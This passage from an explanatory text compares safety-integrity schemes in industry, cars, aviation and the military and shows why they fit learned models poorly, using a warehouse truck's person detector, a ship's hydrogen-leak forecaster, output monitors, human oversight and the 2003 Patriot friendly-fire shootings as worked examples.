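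A safety integrity level (SIL) also covers only failures of the safety function. If a rack hides a worker from both sensors once in ten years, those cases alone would cause 0.0005 deaths a year, 50 times the target. A scanner built to SIL 4 would not prevent any of those deaths.

### Cars: adding three grades

ISO 26262, the car standard, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assume that a function has gone wrong in a certain driving situation, and grade three things:

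| Class | Severity | Exposure (share of driving time) | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Below 1% | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Above 10% | – |

The standard has a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

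Suppose a lane-keeping system steers a car into oncoming traffic on a country road with too much force for the driver to resist. With severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 3, the total is 10, so the steering function needs ASIL D. If the designers limit the steering force so that nearly every driver can hold the wheel straight, the controllability rating drops to 1 and the function needs only ASIL B. But a driver who is looking at a phone won't hold the wheel straight, and if the designers assume such drivers, the function needs ASIL D again.

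Adding is a rough substitute for multiplying because most of the steps in exposure and controllability are about tenfold, and adding exponents multiplies the numbers. The International Maritime Organization explicitly adds in its risk matrix, where the risk index is the sum of a frequency index and a severity index. ISO 26262 leaves out how often the function fails. The ASIL is a requirement on that failure rate, so engineers set it before they know the rate.

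### Aircraft: from failure condition to level

Aviation engineers work from the severity of a failure condition, such as losing all displays during a landing, to a design assurance level (DAL) for the software involved. DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software, attaches a number of objectives to each level:

| Failure condition | DAL | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
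| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 |

A program that recognises runways in camera images would be level E if it only labelled a map for passengers, and level A if it guided the plane down in fog with nothing to catch its errors.

Regulators also set numerical limits, from one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to one major failure per 100,000. Engineers use hardware failure rates to calculate whether a design meets these limits. They do not assign the software a failure probability, so the DAL is the only measure of how much they can rely on it.

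### Military software: how much the software controls

The Department of Defense explains in MIL-STD-882E why it treats software differently from hardware. Estimating the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best", and historical data are no basis for it because most software is specific to one application. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5:

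| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous:** controls hardware, and nothing can step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Semi-autonomous:** controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Redundant fault-tolerant:** gives commands that take effect only with another control, or has several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
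| **Influential:** informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the truck, the detector controls the brakes and a mistake could kill, so its index is 1. Adding one laser scanner makes the detector semi-autonomous, but the index for catastrophic harm remains 1. If the detector only counted people for a monthly report on how busy the aisles were, it would count as influential, with an index no stricter than 3. In the photo album, the detector has no safety impact.

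This scheme suits AI better than the others in one respect, because an assessor can describe what a model controls without knowing how often it errs. Its weakness is that the index does not depend on exposure, so a truck that meets one worker a year gets the same index as one that meets 1,000.

### What a higher level costs

Each higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires more work. IEC 61508 requires low rigour in project management and documentation at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends that developers analyse the error-prone parts of a programming language systematically or with software tools. Developers also have fewer tools to choose from. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, bars one graphical programming language above SIL 2 and forbids loops in the text language it permits for safety functions. In the process industry,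 independent assessors must review the system before it starts operating and at intervals afterwards, for example every five years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

For aircraft, the amount of testing rises with the level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

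The military index determines how much of the software's development safety engineers analyse. With an index of 4 they run only safety tests, while with an index of 1 they also analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code. The Department of Defense's handbook offers example tasks that each project can adapt, whereas the civilian standards set specific objectives.

Leveson thinks such levels of rigour have "no technical or scientific basis". She argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that careful coding does not correct a requirement that leaves something out. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander fits this account, since its software did what the requirements specified. But her argument is weaker than she claims, because coding errors may be rare in accident reports partly thanks to how hard developers of critical software work to remove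 them. Her evidence is still a good reason not to treat a high level as proof of safety, though it gives less support for skipping the work.

### Why the methods do not fit learned models

The required work assumes that people wrote the program's behaviour into its code. Engineers trace each requirement to the lines that carry it out, review those lines and test them. A person detector has no line of code for crouching workers. Its code mostly repeats the same arithmetic with millions of numbers learned from pictures, and processing a single photo may execute nearly all of it. A tester could therefore execute every statement without ever showing the detector a crouching person.

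Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not permit AI in safety functions. The standard calls for a correct specification, but a trained model's specification is largely implicit in its data. It also calls for software simple enough for people to understand and verify, with behaviour they can predict. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, grades the ways of using AI around safety functions, and ISO and IEC are developing it into a standard.

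A safety target can be hard to meet even when the number of trials it needs is manageable. Suppose the owner wants to replace the laser scanner with a second learned detector. By the 3/n rule, about 1,500 clean trials would support a failure rate of 1 in 500. But these trials would have to use workers whom the first detector had missed and who were typical of the people it misses in the warehouse. Even then, the trials would support only the number in the table, and the owner would still need the design evidence that SIL 2 requires.

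Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for today's complex models. They argue that assurance must shift to the data, because the training and test sets now implicitly contain the assumptions that engineers once wrote down. One technique compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. This could catch a warehouse's switch to dim lighting, but it offers little protection if the detector misses people in images that resemble the training data. They admit that the general approach still needs working out, and nobody can yet say how much evidence from data should count as equivalent to ASIL D.

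### New standards for cars and aircraft

Carmakers have had a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that it covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and any component that is not an AI model. Functions that rely on complex sensors such as cameras also fall under a third standard, ISO 21448, which covers harm from the limits of a system that is working as designed. Engineers pass safety requirements down to the AI system and revise the design of the whole function if the AI cannot meet them.

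Skoglund and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. They add a simple monitor, without AI, that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Engineers can build the monitor to a high integrity level with conventional methods. But if it can't catch every dangerous error, the model must still meet some of the safety requirements, and those need the new methods.

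This solution is harder to apply to a person detector, because there is no signal like a battery's temperature to warn of a missed pedestrian independently of the model. A slow warehouse truck can stop for any obstacle its scanner finds, but a car on a motorway can't, because braking for every plastic bag would cause crashes.

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for AI. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's gap analysis, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee then drafted a standard for aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments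 on the draft until mid-September 2025.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE does not expect to publish the supporting information for ED-324, or its analysis of reinforcement learning, until mid-2027. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, issued its own guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later.

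## Lowering the risk by changing the deployment

The owner of the warehouse truck probably cannot show that its person detector is good enough, because current standards fit learned models poorly. The owner can still lower the risk without modifying the model, by changing where the truck drives, how fast it goes, what else can stop it and what the detector controls.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, repeats IEC 61508's order of priority for reducing risk, which puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For an AI system, limiting what the AI can do is a useful further option.

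| Measure, best first | On the truck | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Run the truck only when nobody is in the aisles | Nobody walking in early |
| Add an independent safety function | A laser scanner that stops the truck for any obstacle | A working scanner with a clear view |
| Limit what the AI can do | A speed cap that the truck's AI cannot override | A cap low enough for the floor and the load |
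| Rely on people and warnings | Signs, training, and a supervisor who watches the cameras | Everyone paying attention every time |

Measures near the top also protect against causes that nobody has thought of. If the aisle is empty, it doesn't matter whether the detector misses crouching people, the floor is wet or the manager has raised the speed limit. A scanner deals with the crouching worker but not with the wet floor. The order is only a rule of thumb, though. A fence may do less good than a scanner if workers prop its gate open, so the owner has to estimate the effect of each measure.

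### Walkways and a scanner

Suppose that the owner marks out walkways, and workers now meet the truck 100 times a year instead of 1,000. If nothing else changes, the expected deaths fall from 0.005 to 0.0005 a year. The owner's target is still one death in 100,000 years, so

Required risk reduction = 0.0005 ÷ 0.00001 = 50

Allowed chance of failure = 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02

Painting the floor lowered the scanner's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. This reduced the risk as much as a detector with a tenth of the misses would have.

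However, the remaining meetings may be the dangerous ones. In the earlier breakdown, the detector missed one standing worker in 2,000 and one crouching worker in 20, and ten of the 1,000 meetings were with crouching workers. Walkways keep passers-by away from the truck, but workers picking goods from the bottom shelves still have to crouch in the aisle. If all ten meetings with crouching workers are among the 100 that remain, the detector misses about 0.55 workers a year. The expected deaths fall only to about 0.0027, and the scanner still needs SIL 2. To get the full benefit, the owner would also have to change how picking is done, for example by closing an aisle to the truck while someone works in it.

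The owner can also stop relying on the detector for safety. Suppose the engineers assume that it prevents no collisions, so that only the scanner protects workers. If the scanner fails dangerously, the next worker in the truck's path has a 1 in 10 chance of being hit, and 1 collision in 20 is fatal. Each dangerous failure then causes 0.005 deaths on average, provided that someone takes the truck out of service after the first near miss. To meet the target, the scanner can have at most 0.002 dangerous failures a year, which again corresponds to SIL 2.

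So the owner can either combine walkways with a SIL 1 scanner and depend on the detector's miss rate, or buy a SIL 2 scanner and not depend on that rate. The second option is usually better because the miss rate is the least certain number in the calculation. With a SIL 2 scanner, the owner can retrain the detector, or find out that it is ten times worse than expected, without redoing the safety argument. The detector is still useful for slowing the truck early when a person is detected, so that the scanner rarely has to trigger hard braking while the truck is carrying a tall load.

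A scanner can't protect a worker hidden behind a rack. In the earlier example, such cases alone caused 50 times the target number of deaths. A speed cap near blind corners would help because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A truck that needs six metres to brake at full speed needs about 1.5 metres at half speed. The scanner also makes a truck more likely to stop in front of a fire exit, because the truck stops for every cardboard box. The hazard analysis therefore needs to be reviewed after each new safeguard.

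### Monitors that check the AI's output

A monitor, a program that checks the AI's output for signs of trouble, is a cheaper safeguard than a second sensor. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. They required the detector to stay more than 80% confident about any pedestrian within 30 metres, in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor gave no false alarms. In 100 harder ones, with rain, fog, glare or street furniture in the way, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

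In one of the failures the monitor caught, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and a pedestrian the system had been tracking vanished for 12 frames. In both failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule against labelling a pedestrian as a statue. But the monitor can apply that rule only if it knows the object is a pedestrian. It can get that information from a simulator, but not on a real road when the detector has mislabelled the pedestrian.

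A monitor of this kind can catch detections that waver or suddenly disappear, but not a steady, confident mistake. On the truck, it would have nothing to track if the detector never detected the crouching worker. Catching 29 of 31 failures reduces them by a factor of about 15, but the truck without walkways needs a factor of 500. With only 31 failures in the sample, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

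The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition of TR 5469, recommends a system that can tolerate an AI failure over one that merely has a better AI. It offers three designs, which engineers can combine:

- **A backup without AI** takes over when a monitor detects a problem. It has to take over while a safe state is still within reach. A truck two metres from a worker that needs six metres to stop is already too close.
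- **A supervisor** keeps the AI's commands within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI ends up doing whatever the limiter would have done, and there is little point in having it.
- **Several models vote.** Models with the same training data tend to make the same mistakes, so engineers should vary the data, the labelling rules, the development teams and the sensors.

Engineers may build the monitor itself with AI, but they then have to justify how independent it is of the AI it watches.

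### Six ways to use AI around a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also defines six usage levels based on how closely an AI is involved in safety. The table illustrates them with invented examples from the truck.

| Level | Role of the AI | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector alone triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model reports that the scanner's window is dirty |
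| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | A model works out the stopping rule that the finished controller applies |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the truck early, so the scanner has to act less often |
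| D | Not part of the safety function, and separated so well that it cannot affect it | The detector counts people for a monthly report |

A second grade sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and for Class III nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

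The two grades together determine what engineers may do. At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning while in service. The same Class III detector that has no accepted route as the truck's emergency stop can therefore be used as a people counter with existing methods.

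The scheme's levels don't account for how bad an accident would be, so engineers still have to work out a SIL separately. ISO/IEC also present the classification as an example, and for Class II, engineers have to assemble the "appropriate set of requirements" themselves.

A successor, TS 22440, should fill some of these gaps. Part 1 contains requirements and Part 2 contains guidance, according to notices from the German and British standards bodies (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*). Both parts cover the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The IET had expected the specification to appear in 2026.

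Keeping AI out of safety functions may also lead to deaths that an AI could have prevented. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post by the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. Kindermann suggests that engineers may one day have to explain why they left it out instead. The IET agrees that AI might control dangers that nobody could control before, but doubts that people can trust it enough to let it replace conventional safety systems. Level C offers a compromise in which an AI can add protection that the safety argument doesn't rely on.

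### A hydrogen leak on a ship

Ships that run on compressed hydrogen refuel from the shore, and a leak can fill the closed room where the fuel pipe meets the tank. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, and it burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%. When the sensors measure 4%, a conventional controller closes the valves and stops the pumps. This shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so operators would like to act sooner, for example by slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation.

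Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed an AI system to warn them. TS 22440 was still under development when they wrote, so they worked from TR 5469. The system responds to a leak in four steps:

1. For ten seconds after a sensor first detects hydrogen, seven small neural networks estimate how fast the gas is escaping. The system uses the average of their estimates.
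2. A second model forecasts the concentration throughout the room, including places without sensors, and gives a range of uncertainty for each forecast.
3. If the forecast approaches 4%, the display recommends preventive measures, and the operator decides whether to take them.
4. If the measured concentration reaches 4%, the conventional controller shuts everything down, whatever the forecast was.

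Hand-written rules also check the sensor data for missing or frozen readings, and a monitor flags data that look unlike the training data.

Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long with 29 sensors. When they gave the second model the true leak rate, its forecasts were off by 1.8 percentage points on average. With the estimated rate, which is all an operator would have in a real leak, the average error was 2.5 points, which is large when the limit is 4%. The forecasts' 95% ranges contained 99% of the measured values, so they were not too narrow. But they were about 13 points wide on average, which will often leave an operator unsure whether the room will reach the limit. The estimates of the leak rate were also worst for a few of the large leaks. Forecasts this rough could not justify a safety claim, but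 this design doesn't rely on them for one.

Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at level D. That is debatable, because ISO/IEC give an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and this AI's purpose is to avoid shutdowns. The level matters because a neural network at level C would need requirements beyond the existing standards. It also affects the risk estimate. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the AI adds no risk, since the shutdown remains in place and operators should act cautiously when a forecast is uncertain. The AI doesn't make the shutdown less reliable each time it has to act, but it can change how often that happens. If operators trust a forecast that is too low and keep pumping, the shutdown might have to act twice as often and would then fail twice as often.

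The AI also uses copies of the readings from the shutdown system's sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could both reassure the operator and delay the shutdown. The hazard analysis should cover both problems, but neither is a reason to reject the design, which is far safer than letting the AI control the valves.

### AI in industrial plants

Governments have begun to give similar advice about operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because AI may not be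 reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can make up plausible but false information.

They are less strict about other kinds of AI. Small predictive models already run on some industrial controllers, where they detect unusual readings or help to keep a process in a safe state, whereas language models run mostly in companies' business networks. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. They advise owners who do use AI to limit its active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They also recommend sending data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network, because an attacker who manipulates the AI could otherwise use it to reach the machinery.

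The guidance includes a fictional example in which an AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A failure that the AI doesn't predict could be much worse. A factory with a spare generator might lose an afternoon's production, but if the generator runs the pumps that keep a tunnel dry, people could drown. An owner who copied the example without describing what the generator is used for would overlook this risk.

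In a joint 2024 paper, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators weighed the consequence of an AI failure together with how autonomously the AI acts. Their approach resembles the US military's criticality index for software. On such a scale, an AI that drafts a maintenance schedule for an engineer to check would rank well below one that adjusts a reactor's cooling by itself.

### When a person counts as a safeguard

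Human oversight is the easiest safeguard to write into a deployment plan. CISA and its partners expect it to help detect and correct AI errors, but they also warn that operators who rely on an AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand and may miss problems the AI fails to detect. The tendency to trust a machine's output too much is called automation bias.

In Wu and colleagues' randomised trial, physicians left out good recommendations from an AI. This shows that adding a human reviewer to an AI doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both, though the trial did not test how often doctors catch false advice. The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes also did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

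Whether a supervisor can protect workers near the truck depends first on how much time the supervisor has to react. At 2 metres per second, the truck covers five metres in 2.5 seconds. In that time, someone watching several trucks on a screen would have to notice a worker, realise that the truck isn't braking and press a button early enough for the truck to stop. Hardly anyone could do this reliably. During the hydrogen leak, operators may have a minute or more, so their decision has a real chance of making a difference.

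The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. If the AI misses a worker and reports "path clear," a supervisor with a direct view of the aisle might catch the error, but one who sees only the message can't. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

People pay less attention to alarms when many are false. Yang and Wang's monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At 1,000 meetings a year, the supervisor could face 36 false alarms for the one worker whom the detector misses, and might well dismiss the real alarm. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

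If all these conditions hold, the owner can measure how well the supervisor performs. If the supervisor stops the truck in all of 29 unannounced tests with a dummy, the same reasoning as the 3/n rule would support a claim that the supervisor catches at least nine misses in ten. That would reduce the risk tenfold, and without walkways the scanner would still have to reduce it by a further factor of 50, which requires SIL 1. But frequent tests keep a supervisor alert, while in normal operation a real miss happens only once a year. If the supervisor then catches only half of the misses, the scanner needs SIL 2. An owner who hasn't measured the supervisor's performance under realistic conditions should keep the supervisor as an extra precaution but leave any risk reduction from it out of the calculation.

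An owner can also count the same person's alertness twice. The figure of 1 missed worker in 10 who can't get clear already includes the workers' reactions, and any training and warning signs they had when it was measured. Claiming a further reduction in risk for that training would make the truck look safer than it is.

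## Weapons and nuclear command

A weapon hurts people and destroys things when it works properly, so engineers assessing its risk count only the harm that nobody intended. This lets them use much the same methods for a missile as for a warehouse truck, but it leaves some civilian deaths outside the safety assessment.

### Intended and unintended harm

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, aims to prevent mishaps, meaning events that result in unintentional death, injury or damage. A missile exploding in its launcher counts as a mishap, but a missile destroying an enemy tank as planned does not.

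The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines two terms for weapons that perform some functions without an operator. A failure is an actual or perceived loss of a function, or an inability to perform as designed. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

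The directive lists jamming, decoys and other enemy actions among the possible causes of failure. An enemy who discovers what a weapon's software misreads will exploit the error repeatedly, a threat that a warehouse truck doesn't face. Once that happens, the weapon can suddenly fail far more often than it did in tests.

The directive tells designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The qualification is reasonable because a weapon often has no safe state. Stopping is usually safe for a self-driving truck when its software is uncertain, but an air-defence battery that does not fire may let a missile kill the people it protects. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

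Whether an attack is lawful under the law of armed conflict is a separate question from whether it is an unintended engagement. The law requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may carry out an attack they expect to kill civilians, provided that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Suppose a commander bombs an ammunition store, expecting to kill two civilians who live next door. If the attack is lawful and goes as planned, those deaths are not an unintended engagement. If software mistakes a bakery for the store, the strike is an unintended engagement, but the commander may have broken no law if the mistake was reasonable.

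A weapon with few unintended engagements may therefore still kill many civilians, and a serious fault in the weapon may come to light during a lawful strike. The directive requires both a legal review and testing, and neither can replace the other.

### The same model in different military jobs

The harm an AI error can cause varies as much between military uses as it does between AI in a photo album and AI in a truck. The times in this table are approximate.

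| Use of the AI | What an error can lead to | How fast | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning supplies | A unit runs short of parts or ammunition | Days | Supply officers who check the plan against their stock |
| Summarising intelligence | A commander misjudges where the enemy is | Hours or days | Analysts who read the original reports |
| Recommending targets | A strike on the wrong people | Minutes to days | The officer who approves the strike, given time and other evidence |
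| Missile defence | The battery shoots down a friendly aircraft or lets a missile through | Seconds to minutes | An operator with an override |
| Autonomous attack | The weapon attacks civilians or friendly troops, and every copy may repeat the mistake | Seconds once it finds a target | Possibly nobody, if it has lost radio contact |
| Nuclear warning and command | A nuclear war that starts from a false alarm | Minutes | Duty officers and the head of state |

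Errors can also pass from one program to another. If one program's summary puts an enemy headquarters in the wrong building, a second program may recommend that building as a target. The approving officer then sees two documents that agree, without realising that the second is based on the first.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a tool that only summarises reports would normally fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the directive to some of the software it now leaves out, though someone would still have to decide where intelligence work ends and targeting begins.

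Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest a more direct control, which is to identify what an AI system could affect in its surroundings and then restrict its permissions to the minimum that the task needs. The summarising model, for example, could be able to read reports but unable to add anything to a list of targets.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

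During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or missiles and can launch interceptors. It classified objects using rules written by engineers, not machine learning, but the accidents are still the best-documented example of what can go wrong when people supervise a fast automated weapon.

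On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so would threaten the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

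A British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the backup modes.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
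- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The next day, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a radar, believing that it was an enemy radar and had locked on to the plane. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, officers had kept launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the system falsely reported a missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further command and killed the pilot, Lieutenant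 Nathan White.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged that Patriot had done well against the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged, but that its identification equipment had performed poorly. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

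There were about 41,000 friendly flights in the war. Suppose the computer mistook one in 1,000 of them for a missile. That would produce 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so about four out of five "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the screen would have been wrong about most of them, even though the computer classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. If there had been as many missiles as friendly flights, almost every "missile" on the screen would have been real at the same error rate.

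Patriot's operators could override the system, but they had too little time and too little information from outside the computer to add much protection. Automation bias made this worse, but a more sceptical crew would still have lacked the information to identify the Tornado. Working identification equipment and a link to other radars would probably have helped more than another person at the console.

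### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces have strong reasons to automate anyway. A person who has to approve every shot can't keep up with dozens of incoming missiles. A drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful if jamming cuts the link to its operator. Robots can go where soldiers would probably die.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, also claims that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. It argues that rivals already use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare, meant to address a purchasing system that was too slow for the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By early December, officials were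 working to near-term deadlines to set it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, where the alternative is often no defence. The argument from precision needs more care because a weapon can accurately hit the wrong target, as Patriot's interceptors did when they destroyed both aircraft. A machine doesn't shoot out of fear or exhaustion, which should prevent some mistakes, but it can make others that no soldier would.

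Autonomy may also protect some soldiers while endangering others. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents because a host country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An accident that kills few people could therefore have large military consequences that a severity scale based on deaths and repair costs would miss.

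### The rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For some weapons, this could mean choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, although even officers have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who thought in 2021 that the policy required a human in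 the decision cycle.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before anyone puts them into service. The officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for instructions
- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
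- engineers have tested it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures
- someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, inputs or use that could make it fail.

A large enough change to the algorithms, the mission, the setting, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review. This requirement addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused software without testing it for the new flight path.

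The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that strike objects such as missiles to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's missile-defence role appears to fit this description. The exemption is reasonable because such systems are defensive and familiar. But in 2003 the danger arose because the computer misclassified an aircraft as a permitted target, and a rule about intended targets doesn't prevent that error. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and safe design. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

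NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that, so a later edition may have replaced the 2023 wording. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently already dropped the requirement for human judgement.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but it does not define what human judgement would look like. The reporting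 rule may be more useful than the emphasis on human judgement, because assessors could learn from accidents that might otherwise stay secret.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Teams must assess the ethical risks of each system throughout its life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer to oversee this. A separate 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

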